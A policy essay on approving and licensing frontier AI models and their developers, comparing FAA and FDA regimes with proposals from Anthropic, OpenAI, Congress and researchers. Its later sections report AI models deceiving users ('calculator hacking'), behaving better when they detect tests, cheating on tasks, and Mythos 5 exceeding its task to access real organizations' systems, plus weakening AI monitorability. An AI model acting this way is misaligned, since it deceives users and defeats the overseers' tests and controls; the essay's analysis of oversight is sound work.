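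The administration finished the voluntary framework by its early-August deadline but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On October 30 the government told the group that all 30 relevant records, 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

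Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could copy a published bypass. But the government could say how many models it has tested, how long the tests took and how often it asked for changes without revealing either. So far, the public record consists mainly of one withdrawal and one delayed launch. These cases show that the government can remove a model within hours and that a developer can change its safeguards within weeks, but not whether the government prevented any attacks or would treat two similar models alike.

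### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

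A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators may learn things about the developer that a test of a finished model would miss, such as whether staff follow the safety framework when a launch is running late. But they differ from bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank can't choose or dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them, and the state laws don't require either company to renew the arrangement.

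When a regulator has a statutory right of inspection, a company that refuses access faces legal consequences, as airlines and drug plants do. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses. An evaluator without that right can complain publicly or leave if Anthropic or OpenAI refuses a request, but cannot compel the company to hand anything over.

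Voluntary access still has advantages. A company may show more to evaluators it trusts than to an official who could punish it, and the two sides can change the terms of access faster than a legislature could. METR can also compare two rival developers. However, evaluators who spend months inside a company may become too comfortable with it, as FDA investigators may have at some device plants.

By early December both arrangements were less than two months old, so it was too early to tell whether evaluators would find serious problems or whether companies would fix them. The arrangements would face a better test if METR wanted to publish something that could delay an important launch. Readers could learn more from any resulting dispute if the evaluators also disclosed what they had asked to see, what the company had refused and how much it had redacted.

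## Proposals to approve frontier models, license their developers, or both

Proposals to require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model are several years old. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that also proposes its own plan, describes a licence for AI developers that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined in 2023. To get one, a company would have needed programs for managing risks, testing models, governing data and reporting incidents, and regulators could have audited applicants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements.

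Later proposals differ on whether the government should approve each powerful model or regulate each developer as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have each suggested combining the two. Critics of all these plans would rather rely on ordinary law.

### Approving the model

*Certified Safe* models its plan on the FAA's procedure for type certificates. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee every model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used. The developer would need the agency's approval at several points, most importantly before training and before deployment.

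To get permission to train, the developer would describe the model, its training data and its schedule, and predict how well the model would perform at several stages of training. The developer would have a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too high would mean paying for safety measures it didn't need, and predicting too low might lead the agency to pause the training.

It would also need a data centre with adequate security. The agency could certify data centres in advance, based on how capable an attacker each one could withstand. The plan aims to regulate "precisely the model itself", but it borrows partly from the FAA's production certificates and so includes some inspection of the places where developers make models.

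During training, the developer and the agency would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments afterwards, and the agency would check them. If the model passed, the agency would issue a document specifying how the developer could deploy it and which safeguards had to stay in place. The agency could order a recall if problems appeared later.

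Supporters think this would work for AI because only a few models would cross the threshold and developers already work in stages like those of an aircraft project. They also point out that developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and that having to persuade a regulator would give them a reason to share what they know.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why a test backed by a regulator's veto may do more than a test alone. A company that needs approval will usually test more than it would have chosen to, because the regulator sets a higher standard. Drug companies also make most of their profit from their newest products, so even a rich one will soon need another approval and has to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers depend heavily on their newest models too, so a veto over those models might improve how the whole company behaves.

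As evidence for the FAA's approach, *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. This figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign, although the FAA had approved the design under the procedure that the plan would copy. The plan omits most of the separate checks on factories and airlines, and those checks may have contributed to the American record.

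The plan also acknowledges that a developer could secretly use a model inside the company, deploy a different model from the one the agency approved, or falsify its test results. These are failures of the organization, and a better test of the model would not prevent them. The plan provides for whistleblower protection and broad powers of inspection, and the agency would scrutinize inexperienced applicants more closely. But the agency would not judge separately whether a company's managers were fit to run a frontier laboratory.

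The plan also assumes that each developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, but Anthropic released a newer model about two months after announcing Mythos. At that pace, the agency might have to start work on one application before finishing the last.

Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious and take no position on whether approval is the best policy even for drugs. They argue that the FDA's approach depends on conditions that may not yet exist in AI. The FDA can identify the product it regulates, knows most of the harms to look for, and can see when a company is running trials. Even so, its control is incomplete. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

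They are also wary of relying on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. American drug regulation developed this way. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to remove bad drugs from sale, in 1938 it added review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof that a drug works. But they admit that gradual learning is a poor strategy if the first serious accident is one society can't recover from.

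### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers rather than particular models. (Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, is not the Ball who studied FDA inspections.) They first object to the *trigger* that most proposals use to decide who falls under the rules, which is the amount of computing used in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

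It is also hard to say what counts as training. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If one model generates the data for training another, does the first model's computing count toward the second's total? Legislators could answer these questions, but they would have to keep revising the answers, and companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities.

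Their second objection is that some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has had access to such data. A regulator who examined each model alone might approve both, even though a developer would create a serious risk by letting them work together.

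Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest regulating any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods. The company could then report regularly on new abilities and dangers in all its models, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model had become a new one.

A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that a small company might one day build a dangerous model cheaply. They concede that their approach would not be enough in that case, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

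They support their case by contrasting banks with medicines. American law often regulates banks as firms, they write, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, they argue, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the company does. That is true of the tablets in a patient's cupboard, but the company keeps making more, and a change in its process can contaminate later batches, as happened with valsartan. The manufacturing rules also still apply to the plant after the FDA approves the drug.

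Medicines are therefore a mixed case. This weakens the contrast but helps the broader argument for watching the developer, since regulators have had to watch the makers of even a product as stable as a tablet. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules about models to play a smaller part within rules about the firm. They don't propose giving up product approval, and the example of medicines doesn't support doing so.

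They also do not propose a licence. They leave open what a covered company would have to do. Requirements could range from publishing information to accepting constant supervision like that of nuclear plants. They also consider a hybrid in which training one very large model would bring the whole company under regulation.

### Anthropic's combination

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework that sets thresholds for both the model and its developer. It would cover a company that develops models trained with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

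The company would have to publish and follow a safety framework, certify every year that it had complied, and report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to protect its models from theft. It would test the models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would get access to the company's best models and unredacted reports, and would publish a review.

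Anthropic then lists possible ways to block unsafe models. A government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. One remedy would bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

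This bar on further models connects the two checks. A developer that cheated on the evaluation of one model could not release its next one, however safe the new model was. The FDA can similarly hold up every pending application that lists a badly run plant. But a barred developer could still train new models, and nobody would have assessed its competence before it started training them.

Amodei goes further than his company's framework. He writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high standards, whereas Anthropic presents its remedies as options and says policymakers could start with something lighter.

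The framework also allows companies to look for a lenient evaluator, as manufacturers of medical devices can in Europe. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. If legislators required developers to hire an evaluator but left out the ratings and random assignment, the evaluator would be easier to influence.

### OpenAI's combination

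OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

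The check on the company would be stronger than the check on the model in one respect, because it would recur even if the company released nothing. An outside auditor would examine every year whether the company was following its safety framework and whether its internal controls worked. Organizations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess the company's security and its internal use of powerful models.

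OpenAI argues that CAISI needs time to build its expertise, and that a single gatekeeper should not replace several sources of advice. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI can evaluate only one model at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If three developers submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish only the first in time, and the other two developers could release theirs before the evaluations were complete.

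In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) mainly objects that the rule would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of letting the model go ahead automatically. She accepts that there is a good liberal reason against putting one government censor between a company and the public, but points out that publishing a warning would not prevent a catastrophe and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo one.

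She also objects that the developer would hire and pay its own auditor. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, she thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could build up a private auditing industry. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working methods, no effective rules would be in place for a period.

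OpenAI has since called for stronger action. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that governments should agree on when AI development should slow or stop. He still recommends the June blueprint and does not explicitly ask for an agency with the power to block a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to the rules they propose, so they have useful knowledge of what is practical but also a reason to favour rules that they can meet more easily than their rivals can. Neither proposal would create a full developer licence. A company would not have to show that its managers, procedures and security were adequate before it began training, and there would be no general permission for a regulator to revoke.

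### Permits in Congress

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, comes closer to a developer licence. It would in effect require laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and the government could ban individual employees from the industry for 10 years.

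The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced, and could change the definition as the technology developed. This avoids a fixed threshold that goes out of date, but gives one official a great deal of power. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

Senate negotiators have discussed a less drastic approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

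### The case for neither

Critics doubt that officials could judge these matters well enough to justify the burden of regulation. Libertarian groups opposed FDA-style rules for AI soon after people began proposing them. Carpenter and Ezell summarize the groups' alternative as a mixture of self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits over harm. Under that approach, a developer can release a useful model at once, and courts can examine what went wrong instead of officials having to predict it. Critics can also cite the FDA's long delay in approving propranolol as an example of the harm that caution can do.

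Amodei takes part of this argument seriously. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers of AI would take. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency at first. He thinks the dangers to cybersecurity are now clear enough for binding rules. Other supporters of regulation try to limit the delay. The agency in *Certified Safe* would do much of its work while the model was still training, and OpenAI proposes a deadline.

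Lawsuits also have a limit, since a developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. But the critics are right that nobody has shown an official review would catch the models most likely to cause such a disaster.

A second complaint is that only large companies can afford to comply. *Certified Safe* concedes that its process could overburden small firms and new entrants, and mentions subsidies as a possible answer. Most supporters reply that high thresholds would spare startups. Lehane adds that the big laboratories already set their own rules for frontier risks, so public standards would reduce their power. These answers help companies that stay small, but as Khan observes, OpenAI's audits and evaluations would still work as a "tollbooth" for a startup approaching the frontier, where it would begin to threaten the largest firms.

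Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell give an encouraging example from medicine, where Europe's approval standards were once looser than those of the United States but later moved toward them. That took decades, though, and a developer may be able to move its work abroad faster than a drug company can.

The third complaint is that if the government can block models, politicians could use that power against companies they dislike. The action against Anthropic's models in June 2026, two days after the company published its framework, made this worry hard to dismiss. Anthropic suggests several protections. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, with temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless the court upheld them. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally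 capable models alike, and developers could appeal through a fast court procedure.

These limits would make a formal order harder to abuse but would also weaken the agency. If an outsider found a dangerous flaw after the evaluator had passed a model, the agency might have to wait for the evaluator or the company to accept the finding. Court review would do little about informal pressure. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a judge to overturn. Published standards might help more, since a company that had met them could refuse such a request with less fear of the consequences.

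The table compares the main proposals, with ordinary lawsuits as the alternative.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What is examined | Who decides | What can be suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The model, its safeguards and the security of data centres | A new federal agency | Training, deployment, or a model already in use |
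| Ball and Ramakrishnan | For example, spending $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI | All the developer's risky activities | Left open | Left open |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | The models, and the developer's safety framework, reports and security | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Release of further models and, in extreme cases, use of existing ones |
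| OpenAI | Release of a highly capable model, and yearly audits for large developers | The model, and the developer's controls and governance | The developer, after a federal evaluation | Nothing |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on AI that the secretary defines as advanced | The laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure | A new federal department | Permission to work on advanced AI |
| Ordinary lawsuits | Usually harm to someone | The developer's conduct | A court | Usually nothing, though the developer may owe damages |

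## Which parts of the two regimes would carry over to frontier AI

Some people want an "FAA for AI" or an "FDA for AI", but each agency does several jobs, and some of those jobs would suit AI models much better than others. Carpenter explains in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the FDA's kind of approval assumes the regulator can identify the product, its maker and the likely harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so reviewers know to look for liver damage and how to measure it.

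Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, so the firm is easier to identify than the product, which keeps changing, or the possible harms, which nobody has listed completely. This is a reason to put more weight on checking the organization than US drug law does, at least while there are so few developers.

### Copying

Much of the work behind a production certificate would be unnecessary for AI, because copies of a model's weights are identical. A developer can confirm this by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. The FAA checks individual aircraft and European qualified persons check batches of medicine, but a regulator would gain little from checking individual copies of a model.

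However, identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as customers used it with the same model in a research set-up. Some kinds of misbehaviour were much more common in one than in the other. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the answers. For an AI model, conformity would therefore have to mean that the whole system customers use, including the model's standing instructions, tools and the filters that screen requests, matches the one the regulator reviewed.

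A developer also needs complete records, which can be surprisingly hard to keep. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. There is no suggestion that anyone falsified anything.

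Security matters more for AI than for aircraft, because anyone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model, while building an airliner from stolen drawings still takes a factory.

### Changes

A developer can retrain a model, give it a new tool and change its filters in the same week. A regulator that fully reviewed every change would soon fall behind, but one that reviewed only models with new names would miss many changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model may have caused some of this variation.

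A small change in version number doesn't reliably indicate a small change in behaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This deception was mild, but it appeared in a release that a company might well have classed as a minor update.

The FDA sorts changes in drug manufacturing by how much harm they could do, and a regulator could try something similar for AI. The table gives one possible version.

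| Change to an approved model | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| A correction that leaves the weights, instructions, tools and safeguards alone | Make it and keep a record |
| A stricter filter for dangerous requests | Pass tests agreed in advance, then release it and notify the regulator |
| Further training to improve ordinary abilities | Repeat the main safety tests and give the regulator a short time to object |
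| A tool that lets the model spend money or control other computers | Get approval for the new use |
| A weaker safeguard, or publication of the weights | Get a new approval |

Further training would be the hardest change to judge, because training that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. The developer would first decide which rule applied, as drug companies do, so the scheme would depend on the developer's judgment and honesty. Small changes can also add up to a large one, so the regulator might require a full review every year even if no single change needed one.

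### Operation

A developer that offers its model as a service has duties much like an airline's. It decides who gets access, watches for misuse, reports failures and can withdraw the model within hours. A regulator could make all of these conditions of an organization licence. But a developer that hosts its own model would have to report its own faults, whereas an airline is usually a separate company from the manufacturer and has every reason to complain about a faulty jet.

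Monitoring may also be getting less effective. Developers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its results indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A regulator would therefore have to keep checking whether a developer's monitoring still worked.

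If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can become the operator. The developer can no longer cut off a user, repair a safeguard or recall the model. A regulator could license the large hosting companies, much as each airline needs its own certificate to fly the same type of jet, but this would not cover people who run the model privately.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers separate permissions for training a model, publishing its weights and offering access to it online. Separate permissions make sense because a model could be safe enough to offer online but too dangerous to publish. Before approving publication, the regulator would have to test the model without its safeguards and assume that others would train it further.

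### Use before release

A developer's staff can use a new model before the public does, perhaps to write the company's software or to help train the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and includes a review before internal use begins. It rates *misaligned* models, meaning those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe through use outside the company compared with use inside it. This is the company's own judgment, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse by customers. But if it is right, a regulator that acted only at release would miss the period when misalignment is most dangerous.

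An AI regulator could require a developer to give notice before its staff begin using a new model widely, and could stop that use if necessary, much as the FDA does with a drug's first trial.

The developer would need to send some evidence with the notice. It can learn something about how a model would behave inside the company without first connecting the model to real systems. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent and had a newer model redo the last part of the work, while another AI model simulated the files and services it would have used. When the simulating model had enough information, an AI judge asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

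### How well tests predict behaviour

Aviation engineers work to established standards for how much load a wing must carry. In many drug trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random to separate the drug's effects from other influences. AI testers can run the same model thousands of times at fairly low cost, which is an advantage over both groups, but they have more trouble showing that the results apply outside the test.

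Some of the best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' study of OpenAI's models. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They counted the misbehaviour in these answers and compared it with what happened after the newer model's release. For one of the models, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures. They correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's standard tests, which is little better than tossing a coin. (This comparison leaves out cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5.)

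The forecasts were less useful for predicting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to the unrealistic research set-up, which engineers can improve. Rare disasters are a harder problem, because a test of 1 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

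Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had a model sort records into tests and real use. It recognized at least 98.9 percent of the records from each type of standard test and mistook about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory in Singapore found that several Chinese models could also recognize safety tests and adjust their behaviour.

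A model may behave the same even if it considers whether it is being tested, though the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

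peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 barely changed. The two studies may be compatible, since this line hinted at what the testers were looking for as well as revealing the test.

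If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. But Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the result shows less about the product most customers get. A regulator would need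 to test the model both with and without its safeguards.

Developers acknowledge that their tests have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of the company's methods falls short. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour produce meaningful evidence.

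A regulator could improve the evidence by making developers register their forecasts before a release and later publish how accurate those forecasts were. For now, passing a safety test is much weaker evidence than a successful drug trial, so an AI regulator has more reason than a drug regulator does to keep monitoring the developer after approving its product.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has adopted paired licensing, and a developer called Larkmoor holds an organization licence to train frontier models and use them internally. To keep the licence, Larkmoor must maintain good security, honest records and sound testing procedures. Each model also needs a product approval before outsiders can use it. The FDA found in its Precertification pilot that appraising a company could not replace all its product reviews, which is one reason to require both.

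Larkmoor trains a new model, Wren. It notifies the regulator 30 days before staff begin to use Wren widely, and its organization licence covers this internal use. Larkmoor then applies for product approval to offer Wren as a hosted service. The regulator runs some tests of its own and compares Larkmoor's report with the original test logs. It approves a particular combination of weights, instructions, tools and safeguards, but doesn't allow Larkmoor to publish the weights.

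Three months later, Larkmoor makes a minor update to Wren by adding a stricter filter for questions about biological weapons. When the regulator approved Wren, it also approved a plan for such changes. The filter passes the agreed tests, so Larkmoor releases it and notifies the regulator, and neither permission changes. If Larkmoor also wanted to let Wren make purchases for customers, it would have to get the product approval amended.

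An inspector then discovers that a former contractor can still log in to the computers that hold Wren's weights. There is no sign of theft and nothing is wrong with Wren, so the product approval stands. The regulator instead restricts Larkmoor's organization licence, so the company may not start training a more capable model until it fixes its access controls. If someone had copied the weights, the regulator would also have to reconsider the product approval, which assumed that everyone used Wren through Larkmoor's filters. But suspending the approval wouldn't retrieve the stolen copy, and it might deprive defenders of a model that attackers already had.

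Finally, an employee reveals that managers deleted failed runs from the test report on Wren's hacking abilities. The regulator suspends Wren's product approval because it relied on false evidence. It also restricts the organization licence, so that Larkmoor can't train new models or release updates on its own judgment until outside examiners have checked its other reports. The regulator pauses any pending applications for other models too, so that reviewers don't approve them while investigators still distrust the company's data, as happened with Ranbaxy. If hospitals depend on Wren, the regulator could let them keep using it for a limited time under closer monitoring.

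### When both checks fail together

False records can defeat both a product test and an inspection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers submit 100 dangerous models and the product test misses 20. Inspectors then examine the developers and catch half of those 20, leaving 10 undetected.

Now suppose false records hide 15 of the 20 dangerous models from both checks. Inspectors can catch only half of the other 5, so on average they stop 2.5 models instead of 10, and 17.5 get through.

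Examining the same records more carefully would hardly help. Even if inspectors caught all 5 detectable models, the 15 hidden by false records would remain. If whistleblowers or independent tests instead exposed a third of the false records, and the regulator blocked those 5 models, 12.5 would remain. With these numbers, the regulator would do better to spend its money on evidence that the developer can't edit, such as tests it runs on its own computers.

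A model that recognizes tests could cause a similar failure even if everyone were honest, because it might behave better in both the developer's and the regulator's tests than it would in use. The calculation also leaves out the safe models that each check would wrongly delay, so it can't show whether the second check would do more good than harm.

### Recognizing foreign tests and audits

A developer can release a model in many countries at once, and few governments have staff who can test it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that countries start by comparing methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually explore recognizing each other's results.

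Government AI institutes have published three joint testing exercises, the latest in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the third, which tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

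These exercises help institutes agree on methods, but they don't show that each institute could carry out a whole evaluation that others could rely on. The FDA could watch European inspectors at work before relying on them. The closest equivalent for AI would be for two institutes to test the same model separately and compare results only afterwards. In the meantime, some countries are cooperating more closely. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on good practice in evaluation and share research findings.

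Recognition also requires a foreign institute to have access to the model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A country that relied on AISI's tests before release would have had no result for that model.

The institute may also have to stop testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after Mythos 5 affected real people during tests in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work around the end of September. AISI's openness about the incident is a reason to trust it, but a foreign regulator with no testers of its own would have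 had to wait for testing to resume.

A good test may not apply abroad if customers there use another language, different safeguards or a later version of the model. Governments may also refuse to share tests of hacking ability, which the United States classifies as secret. Audits of developers would probably be easier to share, as drug plant inspections have been, because whether a company protects its weights and keeps honest logs doesn't depend on where its customers live. An American auditor could report the facts and a European regulator could decide what to do about them, as the FDA does with Italian inspection reports.

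But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Other countries would often have to rely on audits by a government that wants its own companies to succeed, and could offer few audits in return. They would need at least the right to read the full audit reports and to send their own inspectors when they had doubts.
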